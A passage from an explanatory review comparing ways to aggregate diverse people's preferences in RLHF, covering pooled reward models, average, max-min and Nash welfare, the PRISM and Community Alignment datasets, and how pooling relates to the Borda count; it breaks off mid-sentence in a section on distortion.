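# Comparing ways to combine many people's preferences into one language model, on demographically diverse data

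## From many people's ratings to one trained model

In language model training, preference aggregation means turning many people's judgments into one model's behaviour. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which makes it fluent but does not determine how it should answer people. So they show people pairs of candidate answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model toward the chosen answers.

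Combining ratings is straightforward when people agree. But people disagree about how an assistant should discuss religion or immigration, and also about length and tone. A developer training one model therefore needs a way to weigh conflicting ratings. One way is to pool all the labels and leave the weighting to the fitting procedure. The alternative is to estimate what each person or group likes and combine the estimates by an explicit rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, supplies three well-known rules: maximize average welfare, maximize the welfare of whoever is worst off, or maximize the product of everyone's welfare.

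### Comparisons, scores and a policy

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of the task, such as dialogue or summarization. Second, they use the fine-tuned model to write pairs of responses to many prompts, ask people to choose between the two responses in each pair, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model gives any response a score that predicts how much people like it. Third, they train the language model to write responses that score well. The trained language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The prompts, the candidate responses and people's choices or ratings together make up a preference dataset.

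Choices are either-or and scores are numbers, so the reward model needs an assumption that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the chance that someone prefers response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being chosen, a two-point lead 88%, and a three-point lead 95%. In the fitting step described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), every recorded choice adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response scored two points higher, and about 2.13 if it scored two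 points lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. Since the formula uses only gaps, adding ten points to every response's score would not change the total.

The last step maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for straying from the starting model:

average over prompts x and responses y of r(x, y), minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the fine-tuned model from which training began, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, however odd it was. With the penalty, a model flexible enough to reach the optimum gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). If two responses started out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring one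 becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 150 times as likely at β = 0.2. Halpern and colleagues conclude that a small mistake in combining people's preferences can grow large once a policy is trained hard to maximize the scores.

Some methods, most famously direct preference optimization, fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Researchers using these methods still have to decide how much weight to give each person's comparisons.

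### What pooling leaves out

These formulas contain no term for the person who made a choice. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard RLHF treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. When groups do differ, fitting a single reward model amounts to averaging their choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Chakraborty and colleagues derive this by showing that the pooled loss is smallest when the model's predictions match that weighted average.

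Pooling labels hides how raters differ. Suppose 70% of labels favour response y over y′. The fitted gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether 70% of raters would always choose y and the rest never would, or every rater would choose y seven times in ten. A developer might well want to treat these two populations differently, but can't tell from the pooled labels which one produced them.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a small example in which the loss matters. Half of a population values three responses at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If a developer pools the comparisons, every pair splits evenly, so the reward model can't identify the middle response as a compromise, and chance variation in the sample may rank one of the extremes first. If the developer keeps the two halves' labels separate, both sets of values can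 be recovered. Max-min and Nash welfare then select the compromise, but average welfare does not, since all three responses average ½. A developer therefore needs a rule for combining preferences as well as a record of who said what. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask how someone who has collected preferences person by person should combine them.

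### The four objectives

The population is divided into units, which may be single people or groups, and each unit i has a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The utility of policy π to unit i, written Uᵢ(π), is the average score over prompts that the unit's own reward model gives to the policy's responses.

Pooled training fits one reward model or policy to everyone's labels together and never computes the separate Uᵢ. It needs no record of who gave which label.

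The average welfare objective, also called utilitarian, selects the policy with the largest weighted mean of users' utilities, Σ wᵢUᵢ(π). *The Sign Estimator* (2025) writes it for language models as mean user utility with the same KL penalty as in ordinary RLHF. This differs from pooling because a single reward fitted to everyone's choices is generally not the mean of rewards fitted separately to each user.

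The max-min objective, also called egalitarian, uses no weights. It selects the policy that maximizes the smallest Uᵢ(π), which is the value for the worst-off unit.

Nash welfare is the product of the utilities, or equivalently their geometric mean. In the weighted version, each Uᵢ(π) is raised to the power of its weight. Maximizing it is the same as maximizing the weighted sum of the logarithms of the utilities, so every utility must be positive. Despite its similar name, Nash learning from human feedback is a game-theoretic method that trains a policy no other policy beats in pairwise comparisons across the population, rather than one that maximizes Nash welfare.

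All three welfare objectives require data showing which labels came from the same annotator. Halpern and colleagues report that if each annotator supplies only one comparison, no procedure can distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, even though an egalitarian objective would treat the two differently. Two comparisons from each annotator are enough, given some structural assumptions about how preferences vary.

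The result also depends on when rewards are averaged. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between averaging each party's rewards before applying the welfare function and applying the function to each outcome before averaging. If a model's answers are worth 10 to one group and 0 to another on half of all prompts, and the reverse on the other half, both groups average 5. Max-min welfare is therefore 5 if the averaging comes first. If the welfare function is applied to each prompt first, the score is 0, because one group always gets 0. Zhong and colleagues average first, as in the definition of Uᵢ above. Someone who objects to being badly served on particular topics might prefer to apply the welfare function first.

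### One family of welfare functions

Average, Nash and max-min welfare are three settings of one formula, the generalized p-mean:

Mₚ = (Σ wᵢ Uᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 its value approaches the weighted geometric mean, which is Nash welfare. As p falls toward minus infinity, the smallest utility dominates the sum, so the value approaches the minimum. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) also let p rise to plus infinity, where only the happiest voter's utility matters. They include this case mostly for completeness and say that it largely represents unfairness.

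The parameter p controls how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone with low utility. A small gain for unit i raises welfare in proportion to wᵢ × Uᵢ^(p−1). At p = 1 the second factor is 1, so current utility makes no difference. At p = 0 the gain counts in inverse proportion to the unit's current utility, and at p = −1 in inverse proportion to the square of that utility.

Weights and p therefore have different roles. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also separates them in a related problem, deciding whose feedback to buy on a limited budget. Utility in that paper measures how accurately the training labels represent a person and does not directly measure satisfaction with responses. The weights set how much each person matters in the application, while a curvature parameter, the counterpart of p, sets how much priority goes to people whom the labels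 represent badly. The paper also proves that when one allocation is uniquely the best for the worst-off person, a sufficiently negative curvature parameter selects it whatever the weights are.

Kim and colleagues cite a result that the p-means are the only class of rules that meets several standard requirements at once, including that a rule treat all parties symmetrically and not depend on the scale used to measure utility. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, start from different requirements, including that adding a constant to the utilities make no difference. They get a family that runs from the average to the minimum without passing through Nash welfare. The parameter of this family is zero at the average, so a parameter of zero need not mean the same rule in different papers.

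### A worked example

Suppose a 70% majority and a 30% minority face three possible policies. The utilities are invented, and each group is weighted by its size.

| Policy | Utility to majority | Utility to minority | Weighted mean (p = 1) | Weighted Nash welfare (p = 0) | Minimum (p = −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **7.3** | 5.01 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 6.1 | **5.92** | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.00 | **5** |

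Each objective selects a different policy. Policy A has the best weighted mean because the majority's high score outweighs the minority's very low one. Policy C has the best minimum, but the majority gets only half of its best possible score, and the minority gains only one point over policy B. Policy B has the best Nash welfare, at about 5.9. Under policy A, a small gain counts 0.3/1 in the Nash calculation if it goes to the minority and 0.7/10 if it goes to the majority, so the minority's gain counts roughly four times as much even though the group is smaller.

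Policy A is best from p = 1 down to about 0.36, the compromise policy B from there to about −4.7, and policy C below that. Nash welfare is therefore well inside B's range, but a developer who sets p near 0.36 could change which policy is best by adjusting p slightly. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can sometimes produce dramatically different policies.

The mean and Nash welfare also depend on how the groups are weighted. If the two groups counted equally instead of by size, policies A and B would tie on the mean at 5.5. Policy B would still lead on Nash welfare, but by a narrower margin, with 5.3 against 5.0 for policy C. The minimum scores would not change. Zhong and colleagues weight all parties equally and call this a modelling and normative choice.

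The table has no column for pooled training because pooling never produces the two utilities. If the three policies were three responses, and people chose between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, about 68% of pooled choices would favour A over B and about 70% would favour A over C. The pooled reward model would therefore rank A first. This agrees with the weighted mean, but the two methods may not agree in other cases.

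The example also assumes that a 5 from one group means the same as a 5 from the other. Comparisons alone cannot show whether this is true. Nash welfare in particular needs an agreed zero point, which the Bradley-Terry model does not set.

### Who counts as a unit

The three welfare objectives specify how to combine utilities but not whose utilities to combine. Each can be applied to individuals, demographic groups, or clusters that an algorithm infers from the labels. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) similarly distinguish what a model should do about disagreement from whose judgments define success.

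The choice of groups can change which policy wins, and max-min is the objective most sensitive to it. Policy C's utility of 5 for the majority, for example, could be an average of 5.5 for people making up 60% of the whole population and 2 for another 10%. If these are treated as separate groups, the weighted mean stays at 5.0, because a mean weighted by group size doesn't depend on how the population is divided. Nash welfare falls from 5.00 to 4.83. The minimum falls from 5 to 2, so policy B becomes the max-min choice if its utilities are uniform within each group.

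Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid dividing people into groups by treating each individual as a unit with their own welfare weight. But few annotators supply enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own. Park and colleagues address this by assuming that everyone judges responses by the same underlying features and that people differ only in how much each feature matters to them. All the labels can then be used to learn the features, and each person's own labels only have to determine a short list of weights. The approach works only if such a common set of features exists.

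Grouping people by demographics pools their preference labels, which makes estimation easier, and the groups have names that the public can debate. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) uses comparisons with known group labels and trains the policy to minimize the largest loss of any group. Loss measures how badly the policy fits a group's choices, so this objective is related to max-min welfare but not identical to it. However, people who share an age bracket or a nationality often want different things. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels most defensible for defining a population and auditing results for it, and a poor basis for assuming that a group has one viewpoint. Finer groups help only up to a point, because a group defined by age, gender and religion together may contain very few respondents.

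But coarser units can hide a model's errors about individual groups. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equal groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a model that swaps the two rates. The model correctly predicts an even split overall but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

Clustering groups people by the preferences their labels reveal. The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices, refits each reward model on its assigned people, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It needs to know which labels came from the same person, but it needs no demographic information. In one test with 60 simulated users of two types, every user was in the right cluster after the fourth round. GPT-4 simulated the users from written descriptions of their tastes, so the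 types were probably much more distinct than any in a real population. Someone must also choose the number of clusters. Park and colleagues show that more clusters describe each person more accurately, but leave each cluster's reward model with fewer labels, which makes it noisier. Clusters can also be harder to discuss publicly than demographic groups, because a developer can say that training will correct a model that serves older users badly, but will find it harder to explain why other users should get a worse model for the benefit of "cluster 2".

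How much this matters in practice depends on real people's preferences. The main evidence comes from PRISM and Community Alignment, two preference datasets with participants from several countries. The first question is whom each objective favours when the utilities come from actual raters. The second is how large the disagreements between groups are, because all the p-means would select the same policy if every unit got the same utility as the others from each policy. The third is how much the answers would change if the researchers had recruited other people, shown them other responses, or scored the outcome differently.

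## What PRISM and Community Alignment record

Calculating the welfare objectives requires a record of who made each judgment, which older preference datasets often lack. Anthropic HH, for example, contains about 169,000 comparisons by 115 annotators but does not record who made each one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) contrast it with PRISM and their own dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Both PRISM and Community Alignment give every participant an identifier and a demographic profile, so researchers can estimate utilities for each person or group. They differ in almost everything else, including who took part, what people asked and how they gave their opinions.

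### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage study that ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023. The researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model. Then 1,396 of them talked with language models.

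Each participant had to hold six conversations, two of each of three types, and wrote every prompt themselves. In unguided conversations, they could ask anything. In values-guided ones, they raised something important to them, such as work, religion or family. In controversy-guided ones, they picked a subject on which people in their community or country would disagree. Because of these instructions, participants talked a lot about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict, and much less about code or office work. Disagreement in PRISM is therefore a poor guide to disagreement in everyday use, and probably overstates it.

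The opening prompt went to four models drawn at random from 21, among them GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid it, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two alternative responses to each later prompt. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep to about 50 words, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. Most models exceeded this length, and the average response has 89 words.

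PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. Only about 30,000 of those ratings come from opening turns, where participants rate responses from different models. The rest come from later turns, where participants rate two responses from the model they already picked, and these scores are higher and closer together. Zhang and colleagues use only the opening turns in their tests on PRISM.

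The opening ratings are also sparse. The average participant saw about 14 of the 21 models and gave each roughly one and a half opening ratings on average. If the policies being compared are the 21 models themselves, one person's utility for a model often depends on a single answer to a single question.

For the UK and the US, Prolific could supply samples that match simplified census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues aimed for 300 people in each country but ended up with 341 in the UK and 386 in the US, because two cyberattacks interrupted sessions and some people came back after others had taken their places. They then dropped people with incomplete or unevenly spread data and matched the rest to the census again, which left 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US. Mismatches of up to about seven percentage points remain. The UK sample has too few people over 65,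 and the US sample has too many White participants.

### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, collected Community Alignment in two waves, in April–May and September–October 2025. They hired 3,603 annotators through a data-labelling company, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Annotators first completed ten practice tasks, some of which tested attention by including only one relevant response among the four. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks. They told annotators to follow their own taste and ignore what the company might value, whereas many labelling projects supply a rubric.

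Community Alignment's annotators began with prompts from a fixed list. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, draft requests on topics such as writing help, travel ideas and career advice, and instructed it to avoid politics, health, hate speech, misinformation and civil rights. Professional translators then produced French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions of the 1,146 English prompts. After the fixed list, annotators wrote their own prompts. The researchers borrowed PRISM's invitation to raise something that represents one's values, including politics and religion, so these prompts are more likely to be political than the ones many annotators share.

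The same Llama model wrote all the candidate responses. Drawing four responses independently from one model tends to give four versions of the same answer. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every candidate offers secular comfort, their choice cannot show whether they wanted a religious reply. Zhang and colleagues therefore used negatively correlated sampling, which means generating the candidates together so that they differ. They did this by instructing the model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values. In the first turn, three responses came from this procedure and the fourth was the model's default answer. In later turns, all four came from this procedure.

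The annotator chose one of the four, and the conversation lasted two to four turns. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

The researchers wanted each country's sample to resemble its users of generative AI in age, gender and education, and its national population in ethnicity, but had trouble achieving this. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and the Indian sample is still 69% male after a second wave that targeted under-represented groups. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected balanced subsets, 2,215 people in total, that come close to the targets on age, gender and ethnicity but are less balanced on education.

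| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | November–December 2023 | April–May and September–October 2025 |
| Participants | 1,500, of whom 1,396 held conversations | 3,603 |
| Countries | 38 of residence, 75 of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Language | 99% English | 66% of comparisons not in English |
| Prompts | All from participants | Fixed list, then annotators' own |
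| Candidate responses | Up to four models out of 21, then two responses from the preferred model | Four from one model, most of them written to differ |
| Judgment | Rating of each response, 1–100 | Choice of one response in four |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median per person | 6 conversations, 19 comparisons | 26 conversations, 67 comparisons |
| Prompts shared by design | None | 2,582 with at least ten annotators each |
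| Balanced samples | UK 243, US 230 | US 350, India 775, Brazil 575, France 225, Italy 290 |

A comparison here means one set of responses to one prompt, however many responses the set contains.

### Ratings carry intensity, choices do not

Suppose one person rates four responses 90, 85, 40 and 10, and another rates the same four 90, 15, 12 and 10. If both had only chosen their favourite, their records would be identical. The ratings show that the first person would hardly mind getting the second response instead, while the other would mind a great deal. Calculating average welfare requires knowing how large these differences are.

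Ratings also order more pairs of responses than a single choice does. If a person gives four responses different ratings, those ratings order all six possible pairs. If the person only chooses the best of the four, that choice orders just the three pairs that include the chosen response. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers can convert ratings into rankings, but not rankings into ratings.

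Ordinary reward model training discards how strongly a person preferred one answer to another. Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses PRISM as its running example. In the entry it prints, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers Jacob Zuma, GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and GPT-4's answer is marked as preferred. The entry doesn't show whether the two scores were 3 points apart or 90. The example also shows that even PRISM contains factual questions, on which demographic groups have little reason to disagree.

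Slider scores bunch at 1, 50 and 100. The slider starts at 50, so some 50s may come from participants who never moved it. People also use the scale differently. Someone who spreads scores from 1 to 100 has more influence on a raw average than someone who stays between 40 and 60, even if they care equally.

A researcher can correct for this by subtracting each person's mean score and dividing by the spread of that person's scores. But everyone's average score is then zero, so the data no longer show whether one person is less satisfied than another with the models as a whole. Max-min welfare depends on that difference. Nash welfare is also difficult to apply. The slider supplies the positive numbers it needs, which a choice does not, but each participant decides privately what "Terrible" means.

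Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are noisy and hard to compare between people. They write that, in hindsight, it might have been smarter to also collect rankings, or to ask what people would pay for a response.

### Shared prompts separate the person from the question

Usually only one person judged each PRISM prompt, so if women score a model lower than men do, they may have different tastes, or they may have asked about different subjects that the model handles badly. In a hypothetical example from Kirk and colleagues, men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 is bad at that topic.

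Some PRISM participants happened to write near-identical prompts. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. But the software drew models at random, so people who asked the same question often saw different responses.

In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same set of responses to each of 2,582 prompts. If six of ten annotators choose one response and four choose another, the split must come from differences in taste or from carelessness, not from differences in what they asked. With only ten annotators, the share of the wider population who would choose the first response could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so a researcher has to combine many prompts before drawing conclusions about a group.

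Comparisons between countries are harder still. The fixed list had only 1,146 English prompts, so the figure of 2,582 presumably counts different language versions separately. If so, people who judged the same version would mostly live in the same country, and a comparison of France with Brazil would depend partly on the translation.

### How much each person contributes

A typical participant in either dataset supplies far more than two comparisons, the minimum Halpern and colleagues give for detecting divisions in a population. Estimating one person's utility takes much more data than detecting those divisions.

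Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often one person prefers the shorter of two responses, and the true rate is 50%. With PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. With Community Alignment's median of 67, it is about 12 points. These margins are optimistic because they assume that comparisons are independent, and turns in the same conversation tend to be about the same subject. If each conversation counted as one comparison, the margins would be about 40 points for PRISM's 6 conversations and 19 points for Community Alignment's 26.

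And that is for a single trait. The shared-features approach of Park and colleagues reduces the data each person has to supply, but with ten features, PRISM would provide about two comparisons per personal weight and Community Alignment about seven. PRISM is better suited to estimates for groups than for individuals. Community Alignment can support individual estimates for its more active annotators, and Zhang and colleagues provide a balanced subset of 1,850 people who each completed at least ten conversations.

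### Who is missing

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries, but nearly half live in the UK or the US. Many regional groups consist mostly of people born in one country. South Africa accounts for 91 of the 118 participants born in Africa, and Israel for 47 of the 50 born in the Middle East. Nine participants were born in India, four in China and one in Brazil. The sample includes 31 Muslims and five Hindus. A study that uses PRISM data to report the preferences of "Africa" or "Asia" should warn readers prominently about these limits.

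Prolific's screening admitted only fluent English speakers, which excludes most of the world's population. The task also did not work on mobile devices, so people who go online only by phone could not take part. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample still leans White, Western and educated.

Community Alignment does much better than PRISM in the five countries it covers, and its Indian sample alone is larger than PRISM's entire sample from outside the UK and the US. However, none of the five countries is in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. Community Alignment also relies more on English than the figure of 66% suggests, because the instructions were in English and every annotator needed some English to qualify. Indian annotators worked in Hindi or English, although about a quarter of them are Dravidian, an ethnic category associated with southern languages such as Tamil and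 Telugu.

Balancing the subsets on age, gender and ethnicity barely changes the skews in education and politics. About three-quarters of the US annotators had completed a post-secondary degree or gone on to graduate study. In Italy, 27% of annotators placed themselves on the left and 9% on the right, although about half declined to answer or rejected the label.

These gaps matter most for the max-min objective, which can protect only groups that appear in the data. The meaning of "the worst-off ethnic group" also differs by country, because Community Alignment divides French annotators into immigrants and non-immigrants, and US annotators into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and other groups. The US is the only country with a balanced sample in both datasets, so it is the best place to check a result from one against the other.

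### Safety ratings and opinion surveys

Researchers who compare aggregation methods also use data that wasn't collected as preferences between responses. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge the safety of conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. Raters answered "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation and political content.

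One part of DICES has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the US and India. The other part has 350 conversations, all judged by the same 123 US raters. After the researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, 104 complete sets of judgments remained. These raters didn't choose their own questions or skip any, so group differences are easier to interpret than in PRISM. However, the groups are small, with between 13 and 25 people in each racial or ethnic category. Each safety rating also covers only one conversation, so a rater who marks a reply as unsafe hasn't indicated which reply would have been better, and might dislike a flat refusal even more.

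Opinion surveys reach far more people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center, each with thousands of respondents, and reports the distribution of answers for 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduces GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The survey's questionnaire has more than 50 language versions, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

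Although GlobalOpinionQA is large, pollsters asked most of its questions in only a few countries, according to *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024). The paper therefore kept only the questions that had answers from all seven countries it compared.

A researcher can turn a survey into training data by treating each question as a prompt and its answer options as candidate responses. If 60% of a country's respondents pick one option and 40% another, the first option wins 60% of that country's comparisons between the two. The resulting data has clear group labels and often large disagreements, which makes it convenient for testing an aggregation method.

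People's preferences between responses show what they want a model to write, which can differ from the beliefs they report in a survey. A person who opposes abortion may still want an assistant to set out both sides. Some PRISM participants asked for models that stay neutral on politics, while others wanted models that challenge their views. People's choices between responses also depend on length, tone and helpfulness, which a one-line survey option mostly lacks.

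Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear how general attitudes carry over to preferences between particular responses. Their separate survey of 15,000 people provides some evidence that attitudes predict these preferences poorly. Value dimensions from the World Values Survey explained little of the variation between countries in people's choices of everyday responses. An aggregation method that reconciles countries' survey answers may therefore be solving a different problem from the one a developer faces when people in those countries use an assistant.

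## The case for average welfare, and why pooled training can miss it

Average welfare has the simplest justification of the three objectives. A one-point gain counts the same whoever receives it, so the best policy is the one that does the most total good. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the users would maximize their expected utility by choosing that policy.

Average welfare also suits the data, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates only gaps between utilities, and those gaps are enough to rank policies by average welfare. Adding ten points to all of one person's utilities raises every policy's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Under max-min or Nash welfare, the same change might lead to a different policy being selected. A developer can also average over prompts first or over people first and get the same result. Each response has a single mean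 utility, which the developer can use as the reward in ordinary RLHF.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave a more formal argument in 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* cites to justify its own objective. The argument concerns lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A policy is a lottery over responses. The theorem has four premises:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of rational choice require.
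2. The collective ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective ranking places them level.
4. The collective ranking treats people symmetrically.

The first three premises imply that the collective ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the fourth makes the weights equal. Guaranteeing positive weights also requires the ranking to respect unanimous preferences. For a fixed population, the policy with the largest sum also has the largest average.

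Critics most often reject the second premise. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it ignores whether people get a fair chance. Suppose two equally large groups want opposite answers to a question, and each gains one point when it gets the answer it wants. A model that always sides with the first group has the same average welfare as a model that picks a side at random each time, so the two are equally good under Harsanyi's premises. On Diamond's view, the second model is better because it gives both groups a chance. Max-min and Nash welfare also favour the second model when applied to each group's average utility, which violates the second premise.

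Amartya Sen accepted the theorem's mathematics but denied that it establishes utilitarianism. The theorem's utilities describe how people choose between lotteries, which may not measure how well off they are. Language model training raises another problem, because annotators compare definite responses and never choose between lotteries.

The fourth premise also requires a common unit of utility. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so that a one-point gap always means a 73% chance of choosing the better response. Someone who clicks carelessly therefore appears to have weak preferences and counts for less in the average.

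### Why developers pool

Pooled training requires no record of who gave which label, so developers can use old datasets such as Anthropic HH, avoid storing personal data, and train without deciding which groups matter. Every label also helps to fit the same reward model, whereas a separate model for each person would learn from only that person's few comparisons.

If everyone has the same utilities, pooling recovers them. Pooling also comes close to the average when people disagree only mildly, because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps. For a response that is one point better, a straight line with the same slope at zero gives a 75% chance of choosing it, close to the logistic curve's 73%. For a gap of 2.5 points, the line gives an impossible 113%, while the curve gives 92%. Pooling therefore departs from the average mainly when some people have strong preferences.

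### How pooling can select the wrong response

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 1.5 points, and the other 40% prefer B by 2.5 points.

| | Share of people | Utility gap | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 1.5 in favour of A | 82% |
| Minority | 40% | 2.5 in favour of B | 8% |
| Whole population | 100% | **0.1 in favour of B** | **52%** |

The average gap is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = −0.1, so B has higher average welfare. But about 52% of pooled choices favour A, and the pooled reward model scores A about 0.08 points higher than B.

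The minority's strong preference has little effect on the pooled labels because its members already choose B 92% of the time, and a stronger preference could raise that by only eight percentage points. Average welfare is higher for B once the minority's gap exceeds 2.25 points, but the pooled labels switch to B only at about 3.7. However large the gap, the pooled model would score B at most 0.04 points above A.

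With a slightly larger majority, pooling would never switch its ranking. *The Sign Estimator* describes a population in which 70% of people prefer one option by a single point. The pooled model ranks that option first no matter how much the other 30% dislike it, so the loss in average welfare has no limit.

The paper also derives a more general result. It describes each user by a vector of weights on features of the responses, and assumes that the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. Pooled training then recovers a weighted average of these vectors, with each user's weight equal to the average variance of their choices. The variance is 0.25 on a comparison where the user is evenly torn, and about 0.01 where the user is 99% sure. As users become more certain, their weights shrink but their preference vectors grow, and with normally distributed feature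 differences the product levels off above zero. Pooling therefore limits the influence of strong preferences but does not remove it, so the paper goes too far in concluding that pooling ignores the most certain users in the limit.

A better algorithm could not fix this example using the same labels. If everyone preferred A by 0.08 points, about 52% of choices would still favour A, but A would then have the higher average welfare. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises whenever choice probabilities are not a straight-line function of utility gaps. One comparison from each person therefore cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average welfare, even with only two responses and unlimited data.

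Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the same failure in terms of the weight that each source of training data receives. If the weights already maximized average welfare, a small change in any source's weight would have no effect on it. Ordinary RLHF guarantees only that these effects cancel out on average across the sources. A developer could therefore often raise average welfare by shifting weight from some sources to others, but would need to know people's utilities to choose the sources.

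### Pooled rewards and the Borda count

With more than two responses, pooled training ranks them by the Borda count, a voting rule. In an election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below that candidate. For language models, a response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate response.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that an idealized pooled reward model ranks responses in this order. When the training loss is at its minimum, no small change to a response's score can reduce it, so the model's predicted win rate for each response, averaged over its rivals, must equal the actual rate. A higher score always gives a higher predicted win rate, so the scores put the responses in the same order as the actual win rates.

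The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that people either love or hate. This partly supports pooling, because the winner is often a compromise. However, the result depends on which other responses the researchers included. Suppose 60% of people always choose A over B and 40% always choose B over A. Now add C, a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B. A beats both B and C 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%, compared with 60% for A. The pooled model now ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

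Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so near-duplicates like C are common. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. Its result depends on the measure of similarity used.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, which can cause worse errors. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a reward model with a linear final layer can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Some developers also replace split labels with the majority choice before training, which would turn A's 52% in the example above into 100%.

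### How much average welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as distortion, the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare of the learned policy. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people get half the average welfare they could have had. If each group in the 60–40 example gets nothing from the response it likes less, A has an average utility of 0.9 and B has 1.0. Selecting A then gives a distortion of about 1.11.

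The analysis considers one prompt and unlimited comparisons. Every utility lies between 0 and 1, and each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model in which the utility gap is multiplied by η. A larger η means people choose more consistently. (η is β in the paper, but β already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) The benchmark is the policy with the highest average welfare among those within the same KL distance of the starting model.

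If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

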